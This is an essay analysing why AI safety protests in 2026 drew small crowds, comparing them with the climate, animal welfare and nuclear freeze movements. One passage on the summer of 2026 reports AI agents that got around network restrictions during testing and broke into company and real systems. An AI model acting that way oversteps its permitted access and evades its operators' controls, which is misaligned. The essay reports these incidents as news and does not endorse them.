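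Organisers of the Boston rally expected speakers on jobs, the economy, democracy, the environment and public safety, according to Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026). At the rally, organiser David Green told Boston 25 News (2026) that people were increasingly worried about the risk AI poses, and the president of the Massachusetts Teachers Association asked for "schools, not screens". These are short local news items, and people who feared extinction may have attended without being mentioned.

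It is unclear how many people took part. UA.News' *More than 50 US cities protest against AI development*, which relies on the broadcaster France 24, reports protests in more than 50 cities, while KQED reports 50 cities and college campuses combined. Neither gives a national headcount. KQED counted about two dozen people in San Francisco. If every site had drawn that many, the total would have been about 1,200. Even 200 people at each of 50 sites would have made only 10,000, compared with the 4 million that organisers claimed for the climate strikes of 20 September 2019.

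In San Francisco, AI safety's own rally on 14 November for a treaty against superintelligence drew roughly six times as many people as the broader freeze walkout had. Part of the difference may be because the walkout was on a Tuesday and the rally on a Saturday, and because the city has an unusual number of people who worry about superintelligence. But if isolation kept AI safety's marches small, one would expect an event backed by nurses, climate groups and the Women's March to draw more people than a narrow one.

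### Whether this is the missing mass movement

Some campaigners think it doesn't matter why people want to halt AI development. Maxime Fournes of PauseAI told the London marchers in February that they had different concerns but had "all arrived at the same conclusion: slow down". A freeze would stop companies from training more powerful models whether its supporters feared extinction or higher electricity bills. In the AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), the writer Naomi Klein calls the fight against unchecked AI development the "most unifying struggle" of her life and sees local resistance as the beginning of a movement.

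People who reject AI safety's main fear sometimes still want outcomes that would further its goals. The novelist and activist Cory Doctorow, interviewed in Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced* (2026), treats AI largely as a labour issue and wants the AI investment bubble to burst as soon as possible so that people can salvage the useful parts. If the bubble burst, companies that could no longer raise money would have to train smaller models, which might slow the most advanced AI more than many safety laws would.

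Working together can also change what people are worried about. Sanders stood with the union leaders in April to talk about jobs, and on 3 September he and the congressman Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. But he had met Yudkowsky and Soares in February, so they may have influenced him more than the unions did. Bill McKibben, in *A human environmentalism*, lists pollution, lost jobs and the chance that AI will kill most people as reasons to stop it. McKibben is another co-founder of 350.org and has spent nearly forty years on climate change, so he did not come to AI through the debates about superintelligence.

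The opposing view is that people stop protesting once their own demands are met. Leicht fears that politicians will satisfy a broad movement with laws that do nothing to prevent catastrophe, and different groups' demands show how that could happen.

| Who | What they ask for | What could continue if they got it |
|---|---|---|
| Humans First | Local control over where data centers go | Building wherever residents agree |
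| Organiser of the Denver walkout | A moratorium in Colorado and rules for data centers | Building in other states |
| Union leaders with Sanders, April 2026 | A pause until displaced workers have a safety net | All development, once the safety net exists |
| Pull the Plug | Binding citizens' assemblies | Whatever the assemblies allow |
| Irreplaceable | A say, a stake and a slowdown | Very little if Congress grants all three, but nearly everything if it leaves out the slowdown |
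| Humans in Control | An international agreement not to build AI that people cannot control | AI that people can control |

Irreplaceable's position is the hardest to judge because its stated aims include reducing existential risk. But AI companies would presumably offer help for displaced workers or protection for children first, because a slowdown would cost them more. Members who had joined over their children's safety might then see no reason to hold out for a slowdown. A PauseAI volunteer would be much less likely to accept such an offer. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* describes Laiba Rehman, who has put her astrophysics degree on hold because she believes AI could wipe out humanity within two years.

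Some opponents of AI have already won protections for their own work. In 2023 about 11,500 American film and television writers went on strike for 148 days, partly over AI. The resulting settlement bars studios from crediting AI as a writer or making writers use it. It was a success for the writers, but it had no effect on how powerful AI systems became.

The nuclear freeze campaign, Irreplaceable's own model, is a more troubling example because its supporters did share a fear of catastrophe. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a resolution in favour of a mutual freeze, then voted later that month to fund the MX, a new long-range nuclear missile. Members of Congress could show sympathy with a very popular movement without giving it what it wanted. The marchers' mixed motives cannot be the whole problem, since AI safety would face this danger even if every marcher feared extinction.

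Motives are also mixed at AI safety's own protests. rf-news' *San Francisco*, a German report on the march of 11 July 2026, counts about 350 people and names six groups behind it, including PauseAI, Stop AI and Stop the AI Race. Many of the marchers were worried about jobs, and some said they were already feeling the effects of layoffs at the city's technology companies. Several of AI safety's largest protests would also be smaller if they were measured only by the people who marched mainly to prevent a catastrophe.

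Opposition to data centers comes closest to a mass movement in the sense used here, since large numbers of ordinary people have kept it up for more than two years. But most of them are trying to control where companies build, and they could win completely while companies go on training more powerful models elsewhere. Irreplaceable seeks a freeze, and a real one would slow the most advanced AI, but it has not yet shown that it can bring out large numbers of people to demand one.

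So far, the support of Irreplaceable's partners has been more visible in endorsements than in turnout. If 1% of National Nurses United's more than 200,000 members had joined the walkout, they would have outnumbered any AI safety march to date. Links' *It's time to confront big tech's AI offensive* calls for organised resistance by unions and communities. A union can support that aim by signing a statement, but getting 2,000 nurses to a protest on a Tuesday would take shop stewards, cover on the wards, and several months of asking people in person. Irreplaceable had existed for about two months when it held the walkout.

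## Whether climate and animal welfare began differently or are only older

Irreplaceable had only two months to organise its walkout, and AI safety as a whole may also have had too little time. Campos and Schiff contrast AI safety with climate change and animal welfare, which they think campaigners presented as social problems early on. If they are right, AI safety's technical framing may have kept it from gaining a public following. But if the other two causes also spent decades among scientists or in small societies, AI safety may lack one only because it is younger.

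### Climate change before 1988

In 1979 the director of the White House's science office asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice on carbon dioxide and the climate. The academy convened a small study group under the meteorologist Jule Charney, which estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. In the report's foreword, the chairman of the academy's Climate Research Board hoped it would help shape national and international policies. These experts were advising officials, much as AI safety researchers later did.

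Congress held its first hearing on the greenhouse effect in April 1980, according to the Pulitzer Center. Before the Charney report, oil companies had reasoned that they did not need to worry about warming if neither the government nor the environmental movement did.

The environmental movement already had a mass following. Organisers of the first Earth Day, in 1970, claimed that 20 million Americans took part. But the American Institute of Physics' *The Public and Climate Change Since 1980* (2025) reports that groups like the Sierra Club, which had known about warming since the early 1970s, gave it little attention. Unlike an oil spill, warming did not seem like a "back yard" issue that would get people to act.

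Early public opinion on climate change resembled public opinion on AI before ChatGPT. In a 1981 survey, 38% of American adults said they had heard or read about the greenhouse effect. When pollsters described the problem, nearly two-thirds called it at least somewhat serious, but most of them would never have raised it themselves. In a Canadian survey, about as many people blamed climate change on nuclear tests or space exploration as on industrial pollution.

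Most climate scientists stayed out of politics, and one explained that in the political arena "you lose credibility". A few, including James Hansen of NASA, talked to reporters. In 1981 his work put the greenhouse effect on the front page of the *New York Times* for the first time, but by 1984 press coverage was falling again.

Hansen's testimony to the Senate on 23 June 1988 had a much greater effect. He had told Senator Timothy Wirth's staff that a hearing the previous November might have worked better in hot weather, so they held the next one in summer. It took place during a severe drought, and the temperature outside set a record for the date. Hansen said with "99% confidence" that a long-term warming trend was under way, and that he strongly suspected the greenhouse effect was the cause. American newspapers published ten times as many articles on warming that year as in 1987, and by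 September 58% of Americans had heard of the greenhouse effect. Later that year two United Nations bodies founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), through which scientists assess climate research for governments.

The American Institute of Physics's account of how warming became a "green" issue favours Campos and Schiff. Environmental groups adopted it because cutting emissions also suited those who wanted to save rainforests, conserve energy or clean the air, but people could have treated it as a technical problem of how to manage the planet's climate. Greenpeace and the Sierra Club, which already had large memberships, made warming a priority. No organisation of that size has made the loss of control over AI one of its main causes.

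### What McCright and Dunlap show

Campos and Schiff's source for climate's early social framing is McCright and Dunlap's *Challenging Global Warming as a Social Problem* (2000), which is mainly about people who denied that there was a problem. McCright and Dunlap searched the websites of American conservative think tanks and analysed 224 documents on climate change from 1990 to 1997. The think tanks claimed that the evidence for warming was weak, that warming would do good if it happened, and that acting against it would do harm. The third claim appeared in 62% of the documents. About three-quarters of the documents date from 1997, when governments were negotiating the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit emissions.

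McCright and Dunlap write that campaigners and scientists had defined warming as a social problem by the early 1990s. They use "social problem" as sociologists often do, for a condition that people have come to recognise as needing action, and such a problem can still need a technical solution. They do not compare a social framing with a technical one, and they report that early news stories relied heavily on scientists as sources. Economic and political specialists replaced the scientists later, as coverage moved from the science to regulations and treaties.

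The dates don't fit "early" very well either. McCright and Dunlap draw on earlier research that found minimal media coverage before 1988. Dunlap (2013) cites their article in *Climate Change Skepticism and Denial* and credits Hansen's 1988 testimony, nine years after the Charney report, with helping to turn a little-known issue into a widely recognised social problem. If public recognition is the test, AI risk arguably passed it in 2023, when the pause letter and the statement on extinction made headlines around the world.

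Opponents of a movement evidently organise without waiting for it to draw crowds. McCright and Dunlap argue that global warming became hard to keep on the public agenda because a powerful opposition worked against it, not only because media interest waned. They treat that opposition as a countermovement, which tends to form when a movement seems to be succeeding. Climate campaigners faced one by the mid-1990s, though they had held no large marches. The AI industry similarly launched its super PAC, Leading the Future, in 2025, when an AI safety protest in London could draw only a few dozen people.

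### The long wait for climate marches

After 1988, climate change had most of what Campos and Schiff think AI safety lacked. Most Americans in a 1992 survey saw warming as a problem, and the big environmental groups were campaigning on it. Yet large marches did not follow within a few years, which suggests that a social framing is not enough to create a mass movement.

Large climate demonstrations took much longer to develop. In Britain, Campaign against Climate Change's *Campaign history* begins with a 2001 rally against President George W. Bush's rejection of the Kyoto Protocol. The first worldwide demonstration took place in December 2005, seventeen years after Hansen's testimony. More than 100,000 people marched in over 30 countries, according to the NZ Herald. TerraDaily reports that organisers counted 10,000 people in London and the police slightly over 4,000.

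The United States was further behind. In August 2006 the writer Bill McKibben, whose book *The End of Nature* had introduced many general readers to climate change in 1989, was preparing a five-day walk across Vermont. McKibben (2006) listed the engineers, economists, pollsters and film-makers working on the problem, then wrote: "What there haven't been, oddly, are any people in the streets." He thought the issue had been "left to the technocrats" and that they were losing. He also thought warming was almost never anyone's first concern, because there was always a more immediate crisis. Much of this would also describe AI safety in 2022.

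Rutland Herald's *Vt. walk aims to spur action on global warming* (2006) reports that more than 200 people set off on 31 August, and quotes McKibben calling the walk perhaps the largest American demonstration yet against global warming. Ten years later, in Seven Days' *Walk of Ages*, he remembered about a hundred people on the first day and about a thousand by the end. He recalled a newspaper suggesting that the thousand might have been the country's largest climate demonstration to date. So eighteen years after Hansen's testimony, the largest American climate demonstration may have been only about three times the size of London's AI safety march of February 2026.

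McKibben may underrate earlier activism because he helped to start the movement that followed. Earth Day in 1990 brought out enormous numbers of people, and warming was one of its many themes. His claim that nobody was in the streets also leaves out the marches abroad in 2005. But Streetsblog (2007) quoted him in the months after the walk as writing that "we don't have a movement", so he was not yet claiming success.

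He attributes the delay to his own mistaken belief, for most of the years after 1989, that he was in an argument and that leaders would act if he supplied enough books, articles and talks. The American refusal to ratify the Kyoto Protocol helped persuade him that he was in a fight with a rich industry. Yudkowsky and Soares also turned to the public only after losing faith in their first approach. In both cases, time mattered partly because it allowed the first approach to fail.

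The climate movement then grew very fast. McKibben and a group of students founded Step It Up in January 2007, and by April it had prompted 1,400 demonstrations in all fifty states. Organisers told The Nation, in *The Making of a Climate Movement*, that people with full-time jobs ran most of the events. In 2009 McKibben's next group, 350.org, coordinated 5,200 rallies in 181 countries on a single weekend. Many were tiny, and the one in Iraq consisted of one woman. The People's Climate March filled the streets of New York in 2014, and the school strikes peaked in 2019.

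The largest American climate march thus grew at least three-hundredfold in eight years. At the same rate, London's 300 marchers would become roughly 100,000 by 2034. Such growth can't be assumed, because most small marches never grow into large ones, and McKibben could draw on environmental groups with millions of members. Still, a march of a few hundred people is weak evidence of a cause's eventual size.

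### Animal welfare's first 150 years

Animal welfare had a moral and public purpose from the start. In 1822 the British Parliament passed the MP Richard Martin's bill against cruelty to cattle. In 1824 the clergyman Arthur Broome called a meeting in London, where a small group including Martin and the anti-slavery campaigner William Wilberforce founded the Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals. The society sent inspectors to the markets and took offenders to court. It soon ran out of money, and Broome went to prison for its debts. It became the RSPCA in 1840, when Queen Victoria allowed it to add "Royal" to its name.

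The society began with a few well-connected men who relied on Parliament and the courts, even though nobody needed special training to understand that beating a horse was cruel. It took many decades to become the large charity it is now. Its early history therefore fits poorly with the idea that a social framing produces a mass movement.

Campaigners against experiments on live animals were more confrontational, though they did not draw huge crowds either. Frances Power Cobbe founded a society to oppose them in London in 1875, and Parliament regulated the experiments the following year. The best-known street protests of this period came in 1907, over a statue in Battersea of a brown dog that had died in a laboratory. Most of the marchers were medical students who wanted the statue removed.

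Campos and Schiff cite Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* (1975) for the early social framing of animal welfare, but it appeared 151 years after the society's founding. It is better evidence about the modern animal rights movement, which many people date from the book. Singer argued that an animal's suffering matters as much as similar human suffering. He described what happened in factory farms and laboratories, asked readers to stop eating meat, and included recipes. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* offered no comparable action that most of its readers could take.

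The framing may well have helped, but the movement still took time to grow. Singer had developed his ideas among a small circle of academics at Oxford around 1970. Ingrid Newkirk and Alex Pacheco founded PETA in 1980 with a handful of supporters, and by about 1990 it claimed more than 300,000 members. In June 1990, roughly 25,000 people marched for animals in Washington, fifteen years after Singer's book. New York's climate march came 26 years after Hansen's testimony, but it drew more than ten times as many people.

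### How Henry Spira worked

Henry Spira, who pioneered campaigns against particular companies, was a New York schoolteacher and former merchant seaman who had campaigned for civil rights and for reform of his union. In 1974 he took an evening course with Singer, then looked for a campaign that a small group could win.

Spira chose the American Museum of Natural History, where researchers were damaging cats' brains and senses to study the effects on their sexual behaviour. He used freedom of information law to get details of the experiments, then asked the museum to discuss them. When it refused, he and his supporters picketed it for more than a year and wrote to the officials and donors who funded it. The experiments ended in 1977. The museum was a good target because few visitors knew that it experimented on cats, and hardly any would have defended the research.

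His campaign against Revlon, which tested cosmetics by putting them into the eyes of live rabbits, followed the same order. Spira first asked the company to pay for research into alternatives, and talked with its managers for more than a year without result. He then formed a coalition of animal welfare groups, which bought a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times* in April 1980 to ask how many rabbits Revlon blinded for beauty's sake. A few hundred people, some dressed as rabbits, then demonstrated outside the company's offices. In December Revlon agreed to give $750,000 to Rockefeller University to look for a replacement for the test. Spira praised the company publicly and turned to its competitors, and Avon and others soon also contributed.

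Advertisements and demonstrations pressured Revlon to seek an end to the campaign, which it could reach through negotiation. Campos and Schiff describe this as gaining bargaining power through adversarial methods and using it through cooperative ones. AI safety insiders have used cooperative methods for years, and protesters have been trying to add adversarial pressure. Unlike Spira and his supporters, however, the two groups seldom act as one campaign.

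The Revlon case also weakens the contrast between technical and social framing, because Spira used public pressure to get technical research that his supporters could not do themselves. The crowd outside Revlon was about as large as London's AI safety march. But Revlon could meet his demand with a tiny fraction of its income and keep selling cosmetics. A pause would stop OpenAI or Anthropic from developing the products their future income depends on, so a few hundred marchers are much less likely to win a pause. Spira's method would suit smaller demands better, such as more money for safety research or access for outside inspectors.

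### Counting the years

Whether AI safety is behind climate change depends on when each cause began. Hansen testified in 1988, and the People's Climate March filled New York's streets 26 years later. The Singularity Institute opened in 2000, so by 2026 AI safety has had 26 years too, and on that comparison it is far behind. But the public has been thinking about advanced AI for only four years, since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Climate campaigners had no mass marches in 1992, four years after Hansen's testimony.

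The table pairs events in the two histories and shows which year of the climate movement AI safety had reached in 2026.

| Start of AI safety | Start of climate | Years to 2026 | Equivalent climate year | Climate protest by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute, 2000 | Hansen's testimony, 1988 | 26 | 2014 | More than 300,000 people in New York |
| The institute's turn to AI risk, 2005 | Charney report, 1979 | 21 | 2000 | A few thousand people at most |
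| *Superintelligence*, 2014 | *The End of Nature*, 1989 | 12 | 2001 | The Kyoto rally in London |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | Hansen's testimony, 1988 | 4 | 1992 | Little protest on climate alone |
| PauseAI, 2023 | Step It Up, 2007 | 3 | 2010 | 5,200 rallies on one weekend |

The first pairing is the least fair to AI safety. Yudkowsky founded his institute to hasten AGI, and very few people had heard of it, whereas Hansen's warning reached most newspaper readers in the country. The Charney report is a better match for the institute's change of purpose in 2005, because both came when specialists in their fields were writing mainly for each other. The match is still loose, because the White House had asked for the report, while nobody in government had asked for the institute's opinion.

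ChatGPT's release resembles Hansen's testimony in its effect on public attention, but it was a product rather than a warning, and many of its users liked it. The warnings of spring 2023 may be a closer match. Counting from them would put AI safety where the climate movement was in 1991, a year earlier than counting from ChatGPT's release. AI safety is ahead by this comparison, since PauseAI coordinated protests in thirteen countries in May 2024, about a year after the warnings. Climate campaigners took seventeen years after Hansen's testimony to hold a worldwide demonstration, though theirs was far larger.

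The last comparison is between organisations instead of ideas, and AI safety fares much worse in it. PauseAI has existed for as long as Step It Up and 350.org together had by 2010, and by then they had coordinated thousands of rallies. They had some advantages, because Americans had been hearing about warming for two decades and many local environmental groups could host an event. PETA is perhaps a fairer comparison. It was also still small in 1983, three years after its founding, and most of its growth came later in the decade.

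The choice of starting dates can be arbitrary, as the comparison with animal welfare shows. If the founding of the RSPCA in 1824 corresponds to 2000, AI safety is now where animal welfare was in 1850, when the RSPCA was a respectable society with a small staff. Matching the publication of *Animal Liberation* to that of *Superintelligence* instead puts AI safety at the equivalent of 1987, when PETA already had far more members than PauseAI has now.

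The most defensible starting point is when many people first heard the warning, because people can't join a cause they don't know about. By that measure, AI safety is young, and its marches are roughly as small as one would expect from the climate movement's history. This leaves less for the framing argument to explain, though it may still help explain the years before 2022, when the field could have reached the public but mostly did not try.

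### What time can and cannot do

*To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, an essay written in the months after ChatGPT's release, uses climate history to recommend patience. It dates serious concern about warming to the 1950s and suggests that climate activists in the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s probably felt as discouraged as AI safety veterans did later. Meanwhile, organisations drafted policies and got to know politicians and their staff. When Congress was ready to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on clean energy in 2022, they could supply many of the policy details. Solar panels had also become about 400 times cheaper since 1975, so politicians could support clean energy without asking voters for large sacrifices.

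The same essay grants that AI will probably develop faster than the climate changes, possibly much faster. That makes the comparison much less reassuring, because a movement that takes 26 years to produce mass protests is of little use to people who expect superintelligence within ten. Even if they accept that AI safety's size is normal for its age, they can still think it is far too small.

Age alone does not produce a movement. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in his 1945 Nobel lecture that underdosing could make microbes resistant to it. Resistant infections now kill more than a million people a year. Doctors and health officials have campaigned on the subject for decades, yet it has never had a mass movement. Climate change and animal welfare were chosen for comparison because they grew, so they make it look as if causes generally grow with time. A fair sample would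 include the many causes that never spread beyond experts.

The years before climate change had a mass movement also included events that may not recur for AI. The IPCC published a series of increasingly certain assessments, and a 2003 heatwave caused about 70,000 excess deaths in Western Europe. Campaigners also had to do the organising that broadened the movement. *Notes from the other existential risk* dates this change to when the movement grew beyond scientists and experts to include school strikes, fossil fuel divestment campaigns, and a lawsuit by elderly Swiss women.

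Other factors could make AI safety grow faster than the climate movement did. McKibben credits the internet with making 1,400 simultaneous rallies possible in 2007, and PauseAI has had better tools since it began. AI safety can also learn from the climate movement's experience and has recruited some of its organisers. If these advantages are real, AI safety's youth is a weaker explanation for its smaller movement than the dates suggest, because it should need fewer years to reach the same point.

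### The nuclear freeze, a faster movement

The nuclear freeze campaign is the hardest case for anyone who thinks that AI safety only needs more time, because the public adopted an expert's demand about a catastrophic technology within about two years. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms control researcher, wrote a short appeal to the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In June 1982 about a million people marched in New York.

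Timing again explains part of this speed. Hiroshima was 37 years in the past. The anti-nuclear group SANE had existed since 1957, and tens of thousands of American women had protested against nuclear weapons in 1961. The American Institute of Physics says such movements rise and fall in cycles of about ten years. Many activists moved from nuclear weapons to the environment in the mid-1960s, then returned when President Reagan took a hostile line towards the Soviet Union. Forsberg's appeal therefore reached thousands of people who already knew how to run a campaign.

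The nuclear freeze campaign also reached people through organisations that met regularly. Religious peace groups, including the Quaker American Friends Service Committee, helped circulate the appeal, and many churches took it up. Churches had halls, mailing lists and congregations that gathered every week, and most already had teachings about war. In a 1983 letter to their members, the American Catholic bishops called for a halt to new nuclear weapons. Some religious leaders have spoken about AI, but PauseAI has no network of congregations to invite to a march.

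Local votes gave supporters something to do before they were asked to travel. In November 1980, voters in three districts of western Massachusetts approved a nuclear weapons freeze, including in many towns that chose Reagan for president the same day. In March 1982, more than 150 Vermont town meetings did the same. The votes had no legal force over missiles, but organisers had to explain the proposal to their neighbours to win, and each result gave newspapers a story and showed supporters that they were not alone. AI safety campaigners could copy this method fairly easily, since residents of many towns can put a resolution on the agenda by petition. The local votes on data centers in 2026 show that people can be drawn to the polls by an issue related to AI, although those votes, unlike the freeze votes, decided what companies could build nearby.

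The most important difference is probably that nuclear weapons already existed and had destroyed two cities. A freeze was also easy to describe, because it meant both governments would stop making more of the weapons they already had, though a pause in AI development is nearly as simple.

Nuclear campaigners also did not need to persuade people that humanity might die out. A person could join the 1982 New York march simply because she thought a war would destroy the city. Some writers had already warned of extinction, but Carl Sagan and other scientists announced the theory of nuclear winter only in October 1983, more than a year after the march. In that theory, soot from burning cities darkens the sky and might threaten humanity's survival.

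## Which events and messages have brought people out

An accident also helped the nuclear freeze campaign. On 28 March 1979, about a year before Forsberg wrote her appeal, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water and partly melted. The governor advised pregnant women and young children nearby to leave, and roughly 140,000 people left the area within days. On 6 May, at least 65,000 people marched against nuclear power in Washington. AI safety had no comparable shock in its first two decades, which might be why so few people marched. It had several in the summer of 2026, so the marches that followed are a rough test of that explanation.

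### What happened around Three Mile Island

In *Resource Mobilization and Citizen Protest in Communities around Three Mile Island* (1981), the sociologist Edward Walsh studied how nearby towns responded to the nuclear accident. A local anti-nuclear group had won little support before the accident. Afterwards it grew, and residents who had never protested founded other groups. Walsh called the accident a "suddenly imposed grievance", meaning a serious harm or threat that people face suddenly and without choosing it. He thought it showed the limits of McCarthy and Zald's view that discontent cannot explain why one movement grows and another doesn't.

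Walsh did not think a grievance was enough by itself. The new groups got help from older ones, and the march in Washington drew on a national movement that already knew how to organise. In 1977, for example, police had arrested more than 1,400 people who occupied the site of a planned nuclear plant at Seabrook, New Hampshire. Walsh and Rex Warland also surveyed the area around Three Mile Island and found that the great majority of residents who opposed restarting the plant's undamaged reactor had given the campaign neither time nor money.

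The Three Mile Island accident killed nobody, and most later studies found little or no effect on residents' health, so an event can trigger protest without having victims. But thousands of families had fled their homes and remembered the fear, and they had a specific decision to fight when the plant's owner wanted to restart the reactor next to the one that had melted.

### The shocks of July to September 2026

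From July 2026, AI companies disclosed a series of incidents in which their AI agents took unauthorised actions. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* describes the first, in which agents got around network restrictions during internal testing and compromised parts of OpenAI's and another company's systems. By September, Anthropic had disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during security tests.

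These incidents were sudden, but they imposed a grievance on hardly anyone. Companies suffered the damage and mostly repaired it themselves. People who read about the agents had not had to leave their homes and had no local plant to try to close. Walsh's idea therefore predicts that the incidents alone would bring out few people. A looser idea of a trigger event, such as the one on Social Change Lab's list, holds that any visible shock can bring people in, so it predicts a larger turnout.

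Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September drew far more public attention. Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026) reports that he had moved from training models to safety research a week earlier and left two months before he was due to receive his equity. Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate* reports that his announcement had over 170 million views. Television networks interviewed him, and a celebrity news site asked the actor Matt Damon about human extinction.

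Others had left AI companies with similar warnings before Coxon. As Understanding AI points out, William Saunders told a Senate committee in 2024 that he had lost faith in OpenAI to make responsible decisions, and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 saying that the world was in peril. Neither warning drew nearly as strong a reaction as Coxon's. But by September, people had spent a summer reading about agents their makers could not control, and many already disliked data centers. The earlier incidents may have mattered mainly because they made Coxon believable.

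He also had help. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that Coxon made the decision alone but then asked people in AI safety for advice, and that a network of nonprofit researchers quickly spread his statements. Organisers have often helped to turn an incident into a trigger event, though some supporters of faster AI development regard the help Coxon received as proof of a coordinated plot. Police in Montgomery, Alabama, arrested 15-year-old Claudette Colvin for refusing to give up her bus seat nine months before they arrested Rosa Parks for the same thing, but local leaders chose not to build a campaign around Colvin. When police arrested Parks, a women's group printed tens of thousands of leaflets overnight, and the bus boycott began four days later.

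Within days of Coxon's resignation, the leaders of rival AI laboratories publicly agreed that it was time to slow down. The effect on the marches is hard to judge. People who had thought of protesters as cranks now heard company heads agree with the protesters, but they could also conclude that the companies were already handling the problem. President Trump replied that a "strong and smart" president was the only guardrail the country needed, which gave the protesters an opponent they had lacked.

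The laboratory leaders' statements also came close to the promise Stop the AI Race had been demanding from each company, to pause if the others did. By November the group was addressing governments instead. Zack Davis, a former software engineer who was at its San Francisco rally, told AFP, in a report carried by Enikos, that if Anthropic alone slowed down, OpenAI would gain a lead, and if the United States alone did, China would.

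### Turnout before and after

Each explanation for the small marches implies something about what should have followed these events.

| Explanation | Prediction for the autumn of 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI safety lacked a trigger event | Much larger marches within weeks |
| The danger seemed too remote or disputed | Larger marches, because agents had done real damage and more insiders had voiced alarm |
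| Technical framing left the public without a role | Larger marches, because "slow down" is a demand anyone can support |
| Insiders kept the public out | Some growth, because insiders were now addressing the public, but limited by the lack of local groups |
| AI safety stood apart from other opponents of AI | The broad October walkout draws more people than AI safety's own marches |
| AI safety is young | More volunteers and local groups first, larger marches later |

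No march grew dramatically. In San Francisco, Stop the AI Race drew nearly 200 people in March, between 200 and 400 in July, and about 150 in November. The London march had about 300 people at its peak in February and "hundreds" in November. The broader October walkout drew about two dozen people in San Francisco.

Successful trigger events have brought people out much faster. The Washington march against nuclear power came 39 days after the accident at Three Mile Island. In 2018 a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida, and 38 days later the students' march for gun control in Washington drew at least 200,000 people. The October walkout came 42 days after Coxon resigned. These examples make shocks look more effective than they are, because people remember the ones that produced crowds. The Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 was one of the worst environmental disasters in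 American history, but it produced no national march of that size.

Comparing turnout can only reveal a very large effect. Reporters who counted the same July crowd differed by a factor of two, so a shock that raised turnout by half could easily go unnoticed. There are also few marches to compare, and their organisers, their demands and the people counting the crowds were different. No one knows how many people would have come in November without the events of the summer. But a response as large as the protests that followed Three Mile Island or Parkland would still have been obvious.

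The largest AI safety march in America took place before the incidents that might have been expected to prompt it became public. Protesters marched on 11 July, about ten days before OpenAI disclosed what its agents had done. Los Angeles Times' *They built AI. Now Silicon Valley workers protest its threat to jobs* (2026) links that month's protests to tech layoffs as well as to fear for humanity.

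Turnout may also have grown elsewhere even though San Francisco's figure was lower in November. Stop the AI Race had concentrated on one city in July, but on 14 November it held rallies in about 20 at once. La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera* reports that about a hundred people came in Paris, according to the director of the French group Pause IA, and that Nate Soares took part in Washington. San Francisco and Paris together had about 250 people. If the other 18 cities averaged 25 each, which is a guess, the day's total would have been 700, nearly twice the highest count for July.

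Sign-ups are easier to connect with Coxon. PauseAI gained 681 volunteers in the week of his warning, before anyone had much time to organise. That is about one volunteer for every 250,000 views of his post. Views are a poor measure of how many people paid attention, since one person can see a post many times and others scroll past it, and PauseAI was not the only group people could join. Still, only a tiny share of the attention led to an offer of help.

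Maxime Fournes of PauseAI called this "the kind of chance we have dreamed of" in a post telling people in AI safety to drop everything. He wanted a global treaty, but supporters had no obvious way to influence one. Understanding AI notes that the House of Representatives had just begun a seven-week recess and that Congress was unlikely to pass any AI law before the new year. Residents near Three Mile Island could attend hearings about a particular reactor, while Americans worried by Coxon could vote in the midterm elections but had no bill before Congress that week to organize around.

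Predictions of a large, rapid increase failed most clearly. The explanation based on the movement's age did better, since volunteers arrived before crowds. But it is also the hardest to refute, because almost any result in the first few months would have been compatible with later growth.

### Grievances closer to home

Some smaller disputes over AI in 2026 match Walsh's idea better. In November the Educational Center for the Arts, a school in New Haven, Connecticut, made an AI-generated poster to celebrate a student named Gabriel. WSHU's *New Haven students walk out over AI* (2026) reports that he was upset that AI companies might use his image for training and that an arts school would use AI at all. He contacted another student, Ash Emka, and they planned a petition and then a walkout. Nearly 200 students took part, and the school marked them absent.

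One school produced about as many protesters as Stop the AI Race had gathered from the whole San Francisco area in March. The harm from the poster was trivial compared with extinction, but it affected someone the students knew, at the school that Gabriel had hoped would be his "escape from AI". The school made matters worse by holding an assembly on the day of the walkout and bringing in an administrator to lead the discussion without telling students that her job included developing the use of AI.

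The students also had the practical advantage of already being in the same building, so they did not need to find a free Saturday or pay a train fare, and they could all see whether their friends were going. The walkout's success may therefore owe as much to the school setting as to the grievance. A campaign against superintelligence would have the same advantages if it could recruit in such places.

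A local grievance does not always draw a crowd. On 20 October, a few dozen of San Diego State University's tens of thousands of students marched to demand that the state university system end its contract with OpenAI. KPBS's *SDSU students call on university system to cancel contract with OpenAI* (2026) reports that the system had paid $17 million for the first contract and renewed it for three years at $39 million, after its campuses had cut jobs. The grievance was real, but it had built up gradually since 2025, and a contract for software that most students did not use was unlikely to upset them as much as a poster of a classmate.

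Parents, who have a more emotional grievance, rallied in seven American cities against Google's AI in schools a week after the November elections. Mother Jones' *Stop stealing our imaginations* (2026) describes families gathered outside Google's New York headquarters. Days earlier, a lawsuit had alleged that Google's chatbot helped a 13-year-old girl in North Carolina plan her suicide on her school laptop. Google said it was taking the allegations very seriously. No attendance figures are available, so it is unclear whether these rallies drew more people than AI safety rallies have.

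The October walkout was an attempt to connect such local grievances with a national demand. At Florida A&M University, students working with Dream Defenders, a racial justice group, joined because of AI surveillance, according to WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout*. One of them was also worried about employers using AI to reject job applicants. AI safety groups would have had little chance of reaching these students on their own. But news coverage could obscure the national demand. FOX 5 DC's *Howard University students to walk out Tuesday demanding data center development freeze* presents the event mainly as an attempt to stop data centers, though it mentions safeguards against catastrophic risks further down.

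### A test of eighteen messages

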